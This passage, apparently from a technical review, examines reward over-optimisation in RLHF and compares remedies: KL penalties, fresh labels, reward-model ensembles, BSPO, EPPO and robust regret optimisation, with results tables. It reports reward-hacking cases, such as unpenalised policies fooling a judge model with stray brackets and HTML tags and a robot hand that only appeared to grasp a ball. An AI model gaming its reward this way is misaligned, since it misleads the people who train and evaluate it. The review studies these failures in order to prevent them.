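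Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as other models whose developers dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, so that the policy could move farther from its starting point. They say that Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Lambert writes that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The two accounts may concern different versions of Kimi or different penalties. A penalty for moving away from a recent policy can steady training without holding the policy near the SFT model.

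The reason Lambert gives for leaving the penalty out is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, as the argument from training data would predict. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model even without a penalty. Omitting it may therefore add less drift than expected.

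### Stability is a separate reason for a penalty

An exact reward doesn't guarantee stable training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch with GRPO, giving a reward only at the end of each task. It penalised the KL divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, training collapsed and the error rose. These experiments had no SFT model, so the penalty only kept the policy from moving too far from the data it was learning from.

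Lambert describes a similar problem in TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that operate a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the coefficient to zero. Instability increased when a task took more than 10 turns and did not occur below 5 turns. He attributes such failures mainly to a mismatch between the model that generates the text and the model being trained. Large projects generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training may also update the policy while a long task is still running.

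Developers now tend to control this mismatch directly. GLM-5's method ignores any token whose probability differs between the two programs by more than a factor of two. Like PPO's clipping, this rule doesn't limit the policy's total distance from the SFT model.

### Rules and judges on the same questions

Developers in these reports may have left out the penalty because their reward was accurate, but they may equally have wanted a faster run or a simpler recipe. Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by training two Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty. In half of the runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the other half, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model scored the policy's response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test problems.

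| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Two of the four comparisons fit the prediction well. With the rule, the smaller model scored 7.9 points lower with the penalty than without it, a gap far larger than the variation between its three runs. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty and ended up much worse than before training, while the penalised model gained 18 points. The judge was given the right answer and only had to recognise a match, but Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised policies fool it with excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which a policy close to its starting point would seldom write.

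The other two comparisons are weak evidence. The penalty lowered the larger model's score by only 0.5 points under the rule, and that figure comes from single runs. It raised the smaller model's score by 3.5 points under the judge, but the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 3.8. The 54-point gain in the last column also comes from single runs, but a gain that large is hard to attribute to chance.

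The 7.9-point loss doesn't show that every penalty is harmful with a rule-based reward. Penalised training approaches unpenalised training as the coefficient approaches zero, so a weak enough penalty would have caused almost no loss, though it would presumably have had almost no benefit either.

Rules can also reward the wrong thing. In these runs, the rule-based reward added one part for a correct answer to another for using the required format. Without regularisation, the smaller model mostly learned the format, which was easier, and answered fewer questions correctly than it did with gradient regularisation. The check was accurate, but the combined reward was an imperfect proxy for mathematical ability.

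Ackermann and colleagues report a subtler case on MATH, a harder set of problems. They grouped question categories by how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered them correctly before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000, unregularised training raised accuracy on the easiest group from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. That label is debatable, because the correct answers deserved their reward and overfitting to the training questions could produce the same pattern. Either way, longer training can fail to help even when the answer key is correct.

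### Fresh labels

When no rule can check the answer, developers can try to improve the learned reward. The most direct method is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their online labelling. Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to predict how much this should help.

Suppose a policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence from the SFT model, in k equal rounds, and developers retrain the reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k. If the law's fitted constants α and β stay the same and the distances add up, one round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) in true reward. All k rounds together gain

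$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Fresh labels therefore add β·d·log k to the gain, where β is the fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. In the earlier illustration, with α at 1 and β at 0.4, a single round peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds 0.4 × 4.5 × log 4, or about 2.5, for a total of 4.3. If each of the four rounds instead ran to its own peak, the policy would go farther and the total gain would be 4 × 1.8, or 7.2.

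This can't continue indefinitely, because the formula gives an unlimited gain as the number of rounds grows. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they expect the law to fail at very short distances. They also note that fresh labels leave the α term unchanged. That term includes the loss from selecting responses with lucky errors, which happens even close to the reward model's data.

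Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with simulated labels and found smaller gains than the formula predicts. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. For most methods, the improvement in true reward had slowed by the third round. The gold score turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large divergences.

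Their best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. Pooling helped most between 50 and 200 nats. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, because a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to correct. With this method, responses lost variety, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

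These experiments don't test the formula directly. Like the version that failed here, the formula has each round continue from the policy where the last one stopped. But it also divides a fixed distance into short steps, while Wolf and colleagues let each round run well past its peak. Shorter rounds might have left a policy worth continuing from.

Fresh labels are also the most expensive remedy, since people have to judge new responses in every round. Pooling makes each reward model slower to train than the last, and restarting discards the previous round's reinforcement learning. Distance from the SFT model still matters with fresh labels. Restarting from that model is itself a way of staying close to it, and in all four rounds the proxy's score distribution drifted away from the gold model's again at high divergences, most quickly in the first.

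### Several reward models instead of one

A cheaper approach is to train several reward models on the existing comparisons and distrust responses that they score differently. Models with different random starting settings should learn similar scores for familiar text, where the data constrain them, but may differ on unfamiliar text. Coste and colleagues developed two cautious ways of combining the scores. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score, and *uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

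In an invented example, three reward models score an ordinary response 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and a strange one 5, 1 and 0.

| Way of combining the scores | Ordinary response | Strange response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Lowest | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The strange response still scores higher with a plain average, but not with either cautious method. None of these methods would help if all three models had scored it 5. This is a serious weakness because reward models trained on the same comparisons may share a mistake, such as overrating length, and their agreement would then look like confidence.

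In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare ensembles with the KL penalty indirectly, by testing each against their own method, EPPO. EPPO measures how much the total size of the activations shrinks in the network's final layer, and penalises the policy when this differs from the SFT model's value for the same prompt. This also keeps the policy close to the SFT model, but it constrains one internal quantity instead of the probability of every response. They trained Llama 3 8B with each method and had GPT-4 compare the responses with EPPO's. The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses in percentage points, so a lower number means the other method did better against EPPO.

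| Rival | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 63 | 58 | 48 | 72 |
| PPO, no penalty | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO, KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |

On all three dialogue tests, unpenalised PPO did worse against EPPO than the SFT model it started from. Adding the KL penalty improved PPO's results against EPPO on every test, as one would expect with a learned reward. Neither the penalty nor the ensembles were best overall. The worst-case ensemble did better than the penalty on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm, the penalty did much better on harmlessness, and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble did best on summaries. These margins are only a rough guide, since a method might have weaknesses that EPPO happens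 to exploit.

An ensemble of four needs four reward models in memory, and each must score every response. Averaging the models' parameters into a single network leaves only one model to store and run. Wolf and colleagues tried both approaches with reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither approach was clearly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling all the data, so ensembles may need members that are fairly good.

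### Penalising text outside the reward model's data

The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the SFT model, which can differ from its distance from the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* replaces the penalty's measure with an estimate of the distance from that data. In its method, BSPO, the researchers train the reward model both to score responses and to predict each next token in its training comparisons. These predictions then show which tokens would be normal in that data.

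During reinforcement learning, a token that the data would not contain gets the lowest possible value from the value function, the forecast PPO uses to judge each step. Other tokens keep their ordinary values. In the idealised version, a token counts as not contained if its predicted probability is zero. A network never predicts exactly zero, so in practice someone has to choose a cut-off probability.

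The same paper reports a reward model's accuracy on a language policy's responses, split by whether they resemble the reward model's training data, which is rare in this literature. The researchers collected responses throughout the policy's training and paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens that the data supported, but on 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. These results support the claim that scores become less accurate away from the training data, although unsupported responses might also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

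The researchers tested BSPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxy reward models of three sizes. The gold reward kept rising with all three, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, over-optimised. According to the researchers, BSPO does better than a KL penalty because the region within a given KL divergence of the SFT model covers only part of the text that the reward model can score reliably. BSPO needed negligibly more computation than ordinary PPO, because one network both scores the response and detects unfamiliar tokens.

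BSPO has no effect on the reward model's errors on text that resembles the training data. A flattering sentence made of familiar tokens passes its check for unfamiliar ones, so the method does little about the biases that reward models learn from ordinary comparisons. The researchers also assume a well-trained reward model and leave unfamiliar prompts to future work.

### Robust optimisation

Another approach treats the reward model's scores as uncertain and looks for a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible correction. In the standard form, *distributionally robust optimisation*, a hypothetical adversary can change the scores for each prompt by a total of δ, the *budget*, and the policy is trained to maximise its reward under the worst such change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this is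 too pessimistic and instead minimises the worst-case *regret*, which is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy for the same changed scores.

Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, and the adversary's budget δ is 1. Under the standard form, the adversary subtracts the whole budget from the score of whichever response the policy writes most often. The best policy writes each of the first two responses 50% of the time, as if their scores were equal. Under the regret form, the adversary adds the whole budget to the score of a high-scoring response that the policy underuses. The best policy writes the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, so it hedges but still favours the higher-scoring response.

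For a real model, the researchers turn this into a bonus on the reward for responses that score well but have low probability within the sampled group. The budget grows in proportion to the KL divergence from the initial model, which they justify with the Donsker-Varadhan bound on the reward error. KL divergence therefore determines how much to distrust the scores, but it is not subtracted from the reward.

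The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on dialogue prompts and used a separate, larger reward model as the gold standard. The table gives each method's highest average gain in gold reward over five runs and the KL divergence at which it occurred.

| Method | Peak gain | KL at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 |
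| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 33 |

Robust regret did best, and several methods designed to prevent over-optimisation did worse than plain PPO. This is a reason to be cautious about results from a method's own inventors, including these. The table reports every run at its best point, as if the developer had stopped there. It therefore leaves out part of what the methods are for, such as an ensemble's ability to prevent a later collapse. None of the runs used the usual KL penalty on the policy, so the experiment can't show whether robust regret is better than that penalty.

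The extra computation is small, but the researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the initial budget and tune the other settings. A developer with such a model might prefer to train on it directly, if it is fast enough.

In theory, the method also loses some of the protection that the SFT model provides. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the proxy gives the exploit a score of 5 but its true reward is −5, so correcting the score takes a budget of 10. With exactly that budget, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret writes the exploit 63% of the time, whereas the best KL-penalised policy at a coefficient of 1 writes it 1.3% of the time. The robust policy depends only on the scores, even though the SFT model almost never writes the exploit. In practice, training that starts from the SFT model may never sample such a response.

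### Repairing the reward

The argument for all these remedies is that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward. On this view, the penalty is a stopgap for developers who can't yet afford better labels or a better reward model.

The results so far suggest that restraining the policy still helps after the reward model has been improved, at least when the restraint is EPPO's penalty. Miao and colleagues combined EPPO with two reward models designed to resist exploitation: ODIN, which separates the length of a response from its quality, and InfoRM. Adding the penalty produced better responses than either reward model alone on all four tests. On helpfulness, the combination with InfoRM won 46% of comparisons and lost 17%.

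No method of processing labels can remove the gap between the labels and what people want. Ensembles, BSPO and robust optimisation all use the labels as ground truth. Fresh labels add new judgements, but people can still choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. New raters who could see no more than the first ones would have rewarded the same behaviour.
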